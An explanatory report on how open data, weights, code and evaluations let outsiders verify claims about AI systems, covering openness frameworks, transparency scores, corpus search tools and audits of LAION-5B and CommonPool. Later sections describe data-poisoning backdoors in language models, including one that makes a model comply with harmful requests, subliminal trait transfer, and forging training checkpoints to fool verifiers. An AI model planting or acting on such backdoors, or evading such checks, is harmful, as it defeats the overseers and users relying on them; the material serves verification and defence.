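# How open data, open models and open evaluations help verify claims about AI systems

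## What can be released and what can be checked

Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish claims about which data they used, how well a system scores on tests and how it handles dangerous requests. Most of the current debate concerns foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on broad data and that others then adapt to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. The developer holds most of the material an outsider would need to check claims about such a model. Some developers release the training data, the program code, the finished model or the tests, in any combination, and the combination determines which claims an outsider can check. People call the result "open" AI whether it includes one of these things or all of them.

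Questioning a model cannot establish that particular records were absent from its training data. Suppose a company says it did not train a model on medical records, and a patient who doubts this asks the model to recite her file. If the model produces nothing, she has learned very little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can memorise a passage without ever reproducing it, and that deliberate attempts to extract training text recover only part of it. If the model does produce something that reads like her file, she still can't tell whether it was trained on the file, because language models sometimes complete a passage word for word even though it never appeared in their training data.

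To check the claim, she would need all the training data in searchable form, including the smaller sets the company used late in training to shape how the model answers. If the company started from another developer's model, she would need that developer's data too. She would also need a rule for what counts as a medical record, since a case report in a journal, a discharge letter quoted in a court judgment and a patient's own forum post can all hold similar content. Finally, she would need some reason to believe that the published files are the ones that went into the model, with none left out. Shen and colleagues distinguish precision (whether the developer really used the data it disclosed) from recall (whether it disclosed all the data it used). A claim that something is absent from the training data depends on recall, which is very hard to establish because a checker can't tell what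 to test for without knowing what is missing.

### What verification means

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), the usual starting point, defines verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements" whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments. This excludes much of what developers publish. No particular test could disprove "Our model is safe," but a developer could make a falsifiable claim such as "Our model refuses at least 99 of these 100 published prompts at these settings."

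Brundage and his co-authors distinguish verification in their sense from formal verification, in which a mathematician or a program proves that a technical statement holds under certain assumptions. Few claims about AI development can be proved with that certainty, so they settle for evidence that makes a claim more or less likely. For judging openness, it is useful to define verification somewhat more narrowly, as checking a claim about an AI system against evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. A company's own table of test scores is evidence in the broad sense, but it does not meet the narrower definition because readers must still trust the company that reported the scores.

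Publishing material is one of several ways to provide independent evidence. The 2020 report also covers outside auditors, red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws), rewards for reporting flaws, and secure hardware. It recommends that governments fund computing power for academics so that they can verify industry's claims. This matters for open releases because downloading a model is of little use to someone who cannot afford to run it. The report also notes that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

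### The artifacts

An artifact is anything a developer can release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) sorts a model's artifacts into datasets, code and weights. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 more specific components, including the documents that accompany a model.

Most training data is pre-training data, usually text gathered from the web. Fine-tuning data contains examples that teach the model a role, such as answering questions politely, and preference data records which of several answers people liked best. White and colleagues observe that developers withhold data more often than any other component. They also acknowledge that copyright covers most pre-training data, so a developer often has no right to license it to others.

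Different parts of the code support different checks. Preprocessing code cleans, filters and formats the raw data. If a company claims to have filtered out medical records, readers can see in this code how the filter was defined, but checking whether it worked requires the data. Training code contains the training procedure and its settings. White and colleagues recommend publishing it with the log files from the training run. Inference code runs the finished model.

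Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture determine its behaviour. Anyone who has them can run the model on any input, as many times as they like, without asking the developer or worrying that the developer has changed the model between runs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data. According to White and colleagues, most developers who release models release only the architecture and the final weights.

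A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A series of checkpoints lets outsiders follow how the model changed and compare each stage with what the published data and code should have produced. White and colleagues call checkpoints from key stages essential for deep learning models, along with the final optimizer state (the running quantities the training algorithm carries from step to step). The minimum they set is only the final weights and, where there is one, the optimizer state.

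Evaluation materials include the test questions, the model's answers and the evaluation setup, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and grading code used to produce a score. White and colleagues treat evaluation results, evaluation code and evaluation data as three separate components, partly because code and data need different licences. They also recommend publishing the model's raw outputs, with which a sceptic can regrade the answers without running the model.

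Documentation covers model cards (short descriptions of a model's uses, test results and risks), data cards, research papers and technical reports. A checker can use these to find out what the developer claims and where to look. But they are still the developer's own account, and in White and colleagues' scheme a technical report does not have to include enough detail for anyone to reproduce the work.

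A model is fully open when its developer releases the weights, training data, code, checkpoints and evaluation materials. Even a fully open model differs from the product that people use. Basdevant and colleagues stress that a commercial chatbot is a system, which adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user may never see), content filters and an interface to the model. The company's chatbot may therefore behave better or worse than the downloaded model does in tests.

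The table below sets five kinds of claim beside the artifacts that each one needs.

| Kind of claim | Example | Artifacts a checker needs | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data content | "We trained on no medical records" | Training data from every stage, including the data behind any earlier model it builds on | Whether the published data is complete |
| Training process | "We trained on this data, with this filter, in this order" | Training data, preprocessing and training code, checkpoints, logs | How close a repeat run must come, since different hardware can defeat bitwise reproducibility (the same result to the last bit) |
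| Behaviour | "The model refuses to help make poisons" | Weights and inference code; for a product, also the system prompt and filters | Inputs that nobody tried |
| Test score | "The model scores 82% on this exam" | Weights or stable access, test questions, the full evaluation setup; training data to look for contamination | Whether the test measures the ability it is named after |
| Reason for a decision | "The model rejected this loan because of the applicant's debts" | Weights and the exact input; training data if the reason concerns what the model learned | Whether the method of explanation is accurate |

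Contamination, in the fourth row, is the presence of test questions or close equivalents in the training data. Because of it, what a test score shows about a model's behaviour can depend on what the model was trained on. A checker with the weights and the evaluation setup can confirm that the model scores 82%, but she cannot tell from this alone whether it can solve such problems or was trained on the answers. The last row covers explainability, which aims to give people understandable and accurate reasons for a system's outputs. Weights matter most here, while training data matters for some explanations and hardly at all for others.

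### How much of the data

"Releasing the data" can mean anything from a paragraph on a website to a download of many terabytes. Shen and colleagues divide this range into five levels.

The lowest level is dataset information, which covers how many items the data contains, which sources it came from, whether it includes personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned it. A training data summary, which is published without the data itself, belongs at this level. The next level is supply chain information, which covers who the developer obtained the data from, under what licence, with whose consent, and what the people who labelled it were paid. Both levels produce documents, and a reader with access only to the model can rarely test the claims in them.

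Above these, Shen and colleagues place three degrees of access to the data. With membership access, an outsider can ask only whether a given document was in the training data. With subset access, the outsider can see samples, some of the component datasets, or the prompts that the developer used to generate artificial data. Full access means the entire dataset for one or more stages of training, validation and testing.

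With membership queries, the patient could ask about her own file without seeing anyone else's, but these queries have two weaknesses. First, it is unclear what counts as being "in the data", since a search for exact wording misses a paraphrase, a translation or a copy with typing errors. Second, the answer comes from the developer, and Shen and colleagues note that confirming it requires access to the underlying data. The company's general claim is harder still to check this way, because nobody has a list of all medical records to submit one by one.

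A random sample is better for checking general claims, but it can miss rare documents. If a share *p* of the documents are medical records, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a checker who reads a million randomly drawn documents and finds no medical records can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three documents in a million are medical records. A dataset of a billion documents could still contain about 3,000. The calculation also assumes that the sample is random, and if the developer drew it, the checker has to take the developer's word for that. Confirming that a dataset contains no medical records at all requires the full data. Samples are suited to claims about proportions, such as how well the data represents a population, for which Shen and colleagues recommend a large random sample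 or the full data.

Full access to a dataset does not include every other level of access. Shen and colleagues write that it includes dataset information, membership access and subset access, but they do not list supply chain information. A person could read every file in a dataset and still not know whether the patients consented or what the annotators earned. Checking such claims requires contracts, payroll records or witnesses, and Shen and colleagues expect that inquiries will often have to start with complaints from workers, vendors and consumers.

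They also match each purpose of disclosure with the least disclosure that would serve it. Descriptions are enough to tell someone in general terms whether a model's data contains personal information. To find out whether her own name and likeness are in the data, she needs membership access, which they say no current policy requires. A creator worried about copyright needs the same access.

### Grading openness

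Basdevant and colleagues found that earlier attempts to describe how open a model is treated openness in one of three ways, as a yes-or-no property, a score or a gradient. All three are still in use. The vocabulary is unsettled enough that Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Untangling AI Openness*, proposed replacing the term "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI".

The best-known yes-or-no test is the Open Source AI Definition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which also maintains the definition of open source software, began drafting it publicly in October 2023 and issued it a year later. A qualifying system must come with its weights and code under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it. The developer need not release the full training dataset, but must supply "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent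 system. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, explained this compromise by saying that full datasets can be hard to share and that a stricter rule would disqualify a lot of otherwise open development.

Mozilla acknowledged that some people would object, and their objection is about what "source" means. In ordinary software, source code is what a programmer reads to understand a program and edits to change it. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that rates models, describes a split between those who think training code plays that part for a model and those who think the training data is equally crucial, since the model would do nothing without it. The second group wants full data to be a condition of calling a model open source. Their argument is hard to answer where verification is concerned, because data information is a description, and a model can satisfy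 the definition while the claim about medical records stays as uncheckable as before. But a hospital that lawfully trains a diagnostic model on patient files could never publish those files, so under a full-data rule it could never call the model open source, however much else it released.

The Model Openness Framework replaces the single threshold with three classes. White and colleagues distinguish completeness, which is how many of the components a developer makes available, from openness, which is whether the licences on them permit free use. The distinction is useful because many releases described as "open" have restrictive licences or none. White and colleagues cite a finding that about 65% of the models and 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence.

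Speech Technology's *Standards for Openness in AI Models* summarises the classes. Class III, the lowest, requires among other things a description of the architecture, the weights, evaluation results and a technical report. Class II adds the code for training, inference and evaluation. Class I adds the training datasets, the preprocessing code and a research paper. The classes correspond fairly well to the claims in the table above. A Class III release allows checks on the model's behaviour, Class II makes it possible to repeat the developer's tests, and only Class I allows checks on claims about data. LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* turned the scheme into a formal standard in December 2024.

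White and colleagues made two concessions on data. Class I accepts datasets under any licence or none, which hardly hinders a checker, who needs to read the data more than to have permission to sell it. They also accept links to the raw datasets, together with preprocessing code, when the processed data is too large to distribute. This is riskier, because the owner of a linked dataset can alter or remove it after the model has been trained on the original.

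The European Open Source AI Index rates each component of a model separately, but the same mark for data can cover very different amounts of disclosure. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, explains that the index judges pre-training and fine-tuning data separately because developers often publish only their fine-tuning data. When a developer builds on another developer's fine-tuned model, every dataset in the chain should be public, but Blankvoort reports that developers who claim full openness often obscure part of the chain. The index recognises four forms of data disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. Any one of these earns a satisfactory mark, so a model can count as having "open data" when its developer has released only a list of sources, which is the lowest of Shen and colleagues' levels. Blankvoort acknowledges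 this and advises anyone relying on such a model to check that its data is open enough for their purpose.

In *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2026, François and colleagues offer a framework for describing how each component of an AI system contributes to openness. They deliberately set no list of requirements and do not grade systems. The framework came out of a workshop that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in February 2024, which also produced the paper by Basdevant and colleagues. Mark Surman, a co-author, explains in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that a system can have open weights and closed training data, and that developers and regulators should weigh such mixtures case by case. This approach avoids the dispute over the word "open", and it suits verification, which depends on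 whether the components needed to check a given claim are available. However, a government can't turn the framework into a rule until somebody else decides which components matter.

### How open models are now

Open-weight models are in heavy use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), in its September edition, counted eight of them among the ten models that processed the most text in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many different models. The same edition examined sixteen open releases that Mozilla considered notable and found that none came with the data recipe that the OSI requires. (The ten criteria printed beside that count are those of OSI's older software definition. The demand for data information comes from the AI definition.)

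We can infer little about less prominent releases from sixteen that were picked for prominence. Mozilla's own introduction describes a fully open exception, a national model that a public consortium in Switzerland trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code. Fully open models like this are not the ones most people run. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry an OSI-approved licence, but that this does not mean they meet the OSI's AI definition.

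The most detailed measurements of company transparency come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves. The researchers gathered public information on the other six, with an AI agent searching in parallel. Two people independently scored each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time, and every company could then respond.

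The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

The fall is large, but some of it reflects changes in the test and in the companies scored. Wan and colleagues rewrote the test between editions: 55 of the 100 indicators are new, only 9 are unchanged, and several of the revised ones are stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI were scored for the first time. Every company scored in 2024 had submitted a report, and companies that do so tend to score considerably higher. Still, some of the decline is real. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral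 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost 2 to 6 under the same new indicators, so a harder test probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

Companies that publish a model's weights evidently do not always publish much else about it. Five of the 13 companies released the weights of their flagship models. IBM and AI21 Labs scored an average of 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30, below the mean for all companies.

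A high score is also weaker evidence than it appears that a company's claims can be checked, because a company can meet most indicators by stating something, whether or not anyone can test it. AI21 Labs scored 66 overall but earned none of the five points for data properties, which cover the data's size, languages and subject matter, outside access to it, and whether others could replicate it. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' capabilities, but only IBM and AI21 Labs published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Only IBM released code that lets others train and run its model. Wan and colleagues exclude non-profit and academic developers from the index, so a release like the Swiss consortium's does not enter the average.

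## Searching published training data

The largest public training corpora (collections of text) are too big for anyone to read in full. They hold several trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Reading just one trillion words at 250 words a minute without a break would take about 7,600 years. Outsiders therefore examine a corpus with programs, read a small part of it themselves, or do both.

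### Exact search

The simplest search checks whether a string of words occurs in a corpus, and how often. Scanning trillions of words for every query would be far too slow, so *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search engine built on a suffix array, an index that lets a program go directly to the matching passages.

A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end. The word "banana" has six: banana, anana, nana, ana, na and a. In alphabetical order they are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. The suffix array stores only their starting positions in that order, counting from zero: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. Every occurrence of "an" begins a suffix, and sorting puts those suffixes next to each other. To count them, a program needs to find only the first and last entries of that block, which it does by repeatedly halving the range it searches. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion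 tokens, finding each end takes about 40 halvings.

The index takes up seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for the pointer. For RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index is about 10 terabytes. Liu and colleagues built it in about two days on one machine with 128 processors, and could then count the occurrences of any phrase in under 20 milliseconds on average. They indexed four corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens and put a search page online. The page lets people search without storing the index themselves, but they have to trust its hosts. Anyone who doesn't can rebuild the index from the published code and data.

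Later systems have reduced the storage or time that indexing takes. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps only a sample of the suffix array and a compressed form of the text, and reconstructs the missing parts during a query. Its index is 44% of the size of the corpus, and it made 46 terabytes of text searchable. Queries are slower, at up to 0.4 seconds for a short phrase and 25 seconds for a very long one, and every new corpus needs a new index. *Cascade* (Khan, 2026) moved the sorting to a graphics processor and indexed the Pile, an open corpus of 238 billion tokens, in 37 minutes on one server.

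Exact search is exhaustive, which is its great advantage for verification. If a phrase has a count of zero, it is not in the published files. To test the claim "We trained on no medical records", a checker could search for the fixed headings of a hospital's discharge form, and a count of zero would settle the matter for those headings. It would not rule out misspelled or translated headings, or records from a hospital with a different form. A positive count needs a reader too, because nursing textbooks print sample forms. (Researchers use the same indexes to look for leaked test questions and, in *OLMoTrace* (2025), to match a model's output to training documents, both of which later sections take up.)

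### Looser searches, counts and classifiers

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that also finds passages where words have been replaced by others of similar meaning. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and words of similar meaning have similar vectors. Given "olympics gold medal", the program first lists the substitutes for "olympics" that occur in the corpus, then extends each one with substitutes for "gold", and so on. At every step it discards sequences that never occur in the corpus, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. It also allows for an added or missing word. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds, although the index takes up 21.6 terabytes. The program found leaked test material that exact search had missed, but it can still miss a completely reworded sentence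 because it matches words in order.

Embedding search represents a whole passage or image as a single vector and returns the items whose vectors are closest to the query's. This can find a loose paraphrase or a similar picture, but *SoftMatcha* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the word-by-word method, notes that such searches tend to return texts on the same broad topic. A search for one patient's file would return many texts about illness. An embedding search also cannot show that something is absent, because there is always a closest item, however distant.

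Other methods analyze the corpus as a whole. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. They measured document lengths and counted documents, source websites and common phrases. To find duplicates, they reduced each document to a short fingerprint, or hash, and counted the hashes that recurred. About half the documents in RedPajama and in LAION-2B-en, a set of image captions, were duplicates. Some document lengths were unusually common, often because the documents were generated from a template or cut off at a fixed number of characters. The longest document in two of the corpora was the same encyclopedia of the social sciences, at 28 million tokens.

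A checker can use such counts to test a developer's claim that it removed duplicates, or that a certain share of its data came from one website. The counts reveal little about a single document of ordinary length, origin and wording. Changing one comma produces a different hash, so near-copies count as separate documents.

Classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, can find material that has no fixed wording, such as personal information. They miss some of it and wrongly flag other documents, and when the material is rare in a huge corpus, even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber the real finds. Suppose that 250 documents out of 250 million are medical records, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one harmless document in a thousand. It will find 225 records, along with about 250,000 false alarms that someone has to read.

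### Random sampling

Searches and classifiers depend on what the checker thinks to look for. Someone who reads random documents may notice something nobody had thought of, but will probably miss anything rare.

By the formula given earlier, *n* random draws find at least one bad document with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of bad documents. If 250 of 250 million documents are bad, *p* is one in a million, and 10,000 draws have only about a 1% chance of finding one. A 95% chance requires about 3 million draws. Reading that many documents at one minute each would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and would find three of the 250 bad documents on average.

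Random sampling works well for measuring common material. If a tenth of a corpus is advertising, a sample of 10,000 documents will measure that share to within about 0.6 percentage points. Checkers can also estimate how much a classifier misses by reading a sample of the documents it did not flag. For rare material, a checker does better to have a program narrow down the candidates and then examine those closely.

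### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, searched LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION had released the year before. The dataset consists of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption, and users run a program to download the images. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, was trained on parts of this dataset.

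People in the field had said for some time that the dataset contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but nobody had measured how much. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that researchers cannot legally search for such images and must report any they find. He therefore needed a method in which his team never viewed or downloaded one, and he combined four techniques to do this in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023).

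LAION had published a score with each link for how likely the image was to be unsafe. Thiel's team sent the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches each image and compares its perceptual hash with those of known abuse images. A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that still matches after small changes to the image. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection checked the matches. The team then used embeddings to find the nearest neighbours of each confirmed image and sent those to PhotoDNA. They used a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to look for abuse images that were not yet on any list. Finally, they compared exact hashes in the dataset's own files with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

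The neighbour search found matches far more often than random sampling would have. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches in one segment of the data led to 2,773 candidates, of which about 1,954 were still online. PhotoDNA matched 88 more images, or roughly one in 22 of those still online. Confirmed images make up about one in 5.8 million of the whole dataset, so someone sampling at random would have needed to draw about 17 million images for a 95% chance of finding even one.

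404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the study found 3,226 suspected images and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number is higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, and the images behind them may have been online when developers trained on the dataset. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he found.

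Thiel could do the study only because LAION had published its data, and he suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. But publication had also put the images on the disks of everyone who had downloaded the full set. LAION took the dataset offline at once, but existing copies remained. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that an open dataset is hard to clean or recall when no central body hosts the images. At the end of December 2023, Thiel knew of no platform that had withdrawn a model trained on the data. LAION complained that it had learned of the study from a journalist one day before the study was published, too late to act before the problem became public.

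The dataset's files sat in repositories that record every change, so deleting only the few thousand links to the images would have produced a public list of where to find them. When LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, that August, it removed those links along with tens of millions of others, mostly ones that an automatic filter had scored as probably unsafe, so that nobody comparing the two versions could tell which of the removed links led to the images.

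LAION searched for the links without opening any image. It used 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus more from Thiel, and compared them with hashes of its own entries, which it had from an earlier study of how attackers might tamper with the dataset. It found 2,236 matches, including all 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION calls this an upper bound, since many of the links are probably dead, and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. But the bound holds only for images that the organisations already knew about, and exact hashes miss copies that someone has resized or saved again. LAION concluded that filters alone cannot keep such material out, and it advised other dataset builders to obtain hash lists from expert organisations.

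The dataset had other problems besides abuse images. Human Rights Watch (2024) found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in it, and LAION removed the links that the group reported.

### Personal documents in CommonPool

DataComp CommonPool, a 2023 successor to LAION-5B, contains links to 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers warned that it very probably held sensitive data. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) investigated how much it held.

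The researchers searched a random sample of 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million items. A text-recognition program extracted any writing in the images, and a Microsoft tool flagged possible personal information in that writing and in the captions. Many of the flags were false because the tool mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers, so people checked the flagged items. They found credit cards with security codes, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and birth certificates.

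Hong and colleagues estimated the number of résumés and cover letters in the dataset from a sample of one-thousandth of it. A keyword search of the sample gave 3,770 hits, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Removing fakes and illegible images left 805. They kept only the 168 they could link to a real person through an online profile or news item that shared at least three details, such as a job title and a graduation year. This implies about 168,000 in the whole dataset, with a 95% range of 136,000 to 200,000. The range is narrow for such a small sample because the uncertainty in a count of rare items is roughly the square root of the count, here about 13 either way. They widened the range somewhat because they were making several estimates at once. The estimate is low because the search was mainly in English and the method excluded people without a public profile. Some of the résumés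 disclosed a disability, a criminal-record check or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default to protect privacy, but users can switch the blurring off. The face detector caught about nine in ten faces in the developers' own test, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it misses at least 100 million images of real faces. The dataset also includes the coordinates of every face the detector found, so the privacy measure can help anyone who wants to extract faces.

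LAION-5B's makers offered a search tool so that people could find their own pictures and ask for their removal, but Hong and colleagues point out that a stranger could also use it to collect information about somebody else. They also describe a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked for them to be removed. A LAION author replied that this was up to the website hosting the images.

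By the time of the audit, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. The licence permits commercial use, although the makers meant the data for research, and nobody can say which products were trained on it. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs could lead developers to disclose less, though they note that developers were already secretive. A later section covers how to check data that is too private to publish.

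Both audits also encountered dead links. In April 2025, 21.4% of CommonPool's links no longer worked, so an auditor saw a different dataset from the one a developer could have downloaded two years earlier. A published list of links becomes weaker evidence as more of the links break.

### What reading the data cannot reveal

Data poisoning is harder to recognise in training data than abuse images or passports. An attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them, so that the trained model will behave in a way the attacker has chosen. If the behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, it is called a backdoor, and ordinary tests will usually miss it.

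In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a model. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset. They used a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

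The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The attack was also tested in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Its success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

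Poisoned documents this rare are hard to find by random sampling. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, which is 260 million documents at 1,000 tokens each, so about one document in a million is poisoned. A reader who drew one would also have to recognise it, which is difficult because junk text is common on the web. Elazar and colleagues found ten question marks in a row about nine million times in C4, another open corpus.

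The largest model in these experiments was small by current standards, and the behaviours were simple. In a related test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not examine whether backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive.

Published data still helps a defender. As Souly and colleagues note, the attacker has to commit first, and the defender can inspect both the dataset and the model afterwards. Once somebody suspects a particular trigger, an exact search takes well under a second to find every document that contains it. Such a search may not always be enough. Souly and colleagues also cite Bouaziz and others (2025), who taught a model responses to specific prompts without including those prompts or responses in the training corpus.

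A model can pick up a trait from training data in which no search, classifier or careful reader would find it. Cloud and others reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. Experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers cats, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

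Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on open-weight models and found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, and was strongest when the add-on was medium-sized. It vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning with the model's default system prompt, the share rose to as much as 50.4% when the test also used that prompt, but to at most 13.1% when the test left it out. When they used another prompt for both training and testing, the share reached 97.9%.

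This makes subliminal learning a weak reason to distrust a model whose developer trained all its weights. The problem remains, though, because many commercial fine-tuning services use LoRA. Cloud and others also saw their strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and Nief and colleagues could not investigate those effects because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

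Nief and colleagues also cite a finding by Schrodi and others (2025) that the trait passes from teacher to student through the few positions in the data where the two models would have predicted different tokens, and that masking those positions removes the trait. A checker needs both models and the instructions the teacher received to find these positions, because the numbers alone don't reveal them. A developer who trains on machine-written text would therefore have to publish which model wrote it, and with what prompt, before anyone could look for this kind of influence.

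## Proving that the published data produced the model

Publishing a dataset does not show that anyone trained a model on it. A company could train on hospital records and publish a corpus that contains none, and outsiders who searched the corpus would not find out. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, describes a deception that is harder to detect, in which the developer trains first on data it has scraped privately and then on the data it declares. Any test for traces of the declared data will come out positive, because the model did learn from it. In Shen and colleagues' terms, the disclosure has perfect precision, because the model was trained on everything declared, but poor recall, because the scraped data is left out.

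An outsider needs evidence that the published data produced the model's weights. Training is a computation, so the obvious check is to run the published code on the published data and see whether the weights match.

### Why a repeat run gives different weights

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that a government checking every model by retraining it would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Retraining would also usually produce different weights, even from the same data, because computers round when they add and the order of the additions can vary between runs.

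A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from the left, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and does the same after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order can still change the last ones. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6.

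Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among many parallel units and combines the parts in an order that can vary with the chip and even between runs, which can change how the result is rounded. Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit carries over into every later step. PyTorch, the most common software for training models, has a deterministic mode that gives repeatable results on one machine. According to documentation from Gensyn, a company that builds tools for checking AI computations, this mode does not make outputs match across different hardware, such as the A100 and the H100, two generations of Nvidia chip.

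Someone who retrains a model on the published data and gets different weights can't tell whether the developer lied or the chips rounded differently. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which describes an effort to build fully open search agents, adopts a "relaxed" standard of reproducibility for this reason. That standard is sensible for researchers who want a model as good as the original, but a verifier has to know how much the weights can differ because of rounding alone.

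### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. They were mainly interested in ownership. If two parties claim the same model, the one that trained it should be able to prove that it did.

The developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps and records the training settings, which data went into each step, and cryptographic fingerprints of that data. A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains for *k* steps on the recorded data, and measures the distance between the resulting weights and the developer's next checkpoint. If the distance is below a threshold δ, the verifier accepts that interval of training. The threshold must be larger than the differences that hardware causes, but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. To save work, the verifier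 checks only the intervals with the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, assuming that a forger must make a large change somewhere to connect a false record to the real weights.

Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from finished weights to a plausible training record takes at least as much work as training. This would deter a model thief, who wants to avoid that work. A developer hiding its data has already trained one model and may be willing to do that much work again, so checking which data it used requires a stronger guarantee.

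The argument that forgery would take too much computation did not hold up either. Zhang and others (2022) described how to forge checkpoints along a straight line from some starting weights to the final ones, spaced less than δ apart. The forger also alters the data so that training on it barely changes the weights. When the verifier retrains from one false checkpoint, the result is close enough to the next one to pass.

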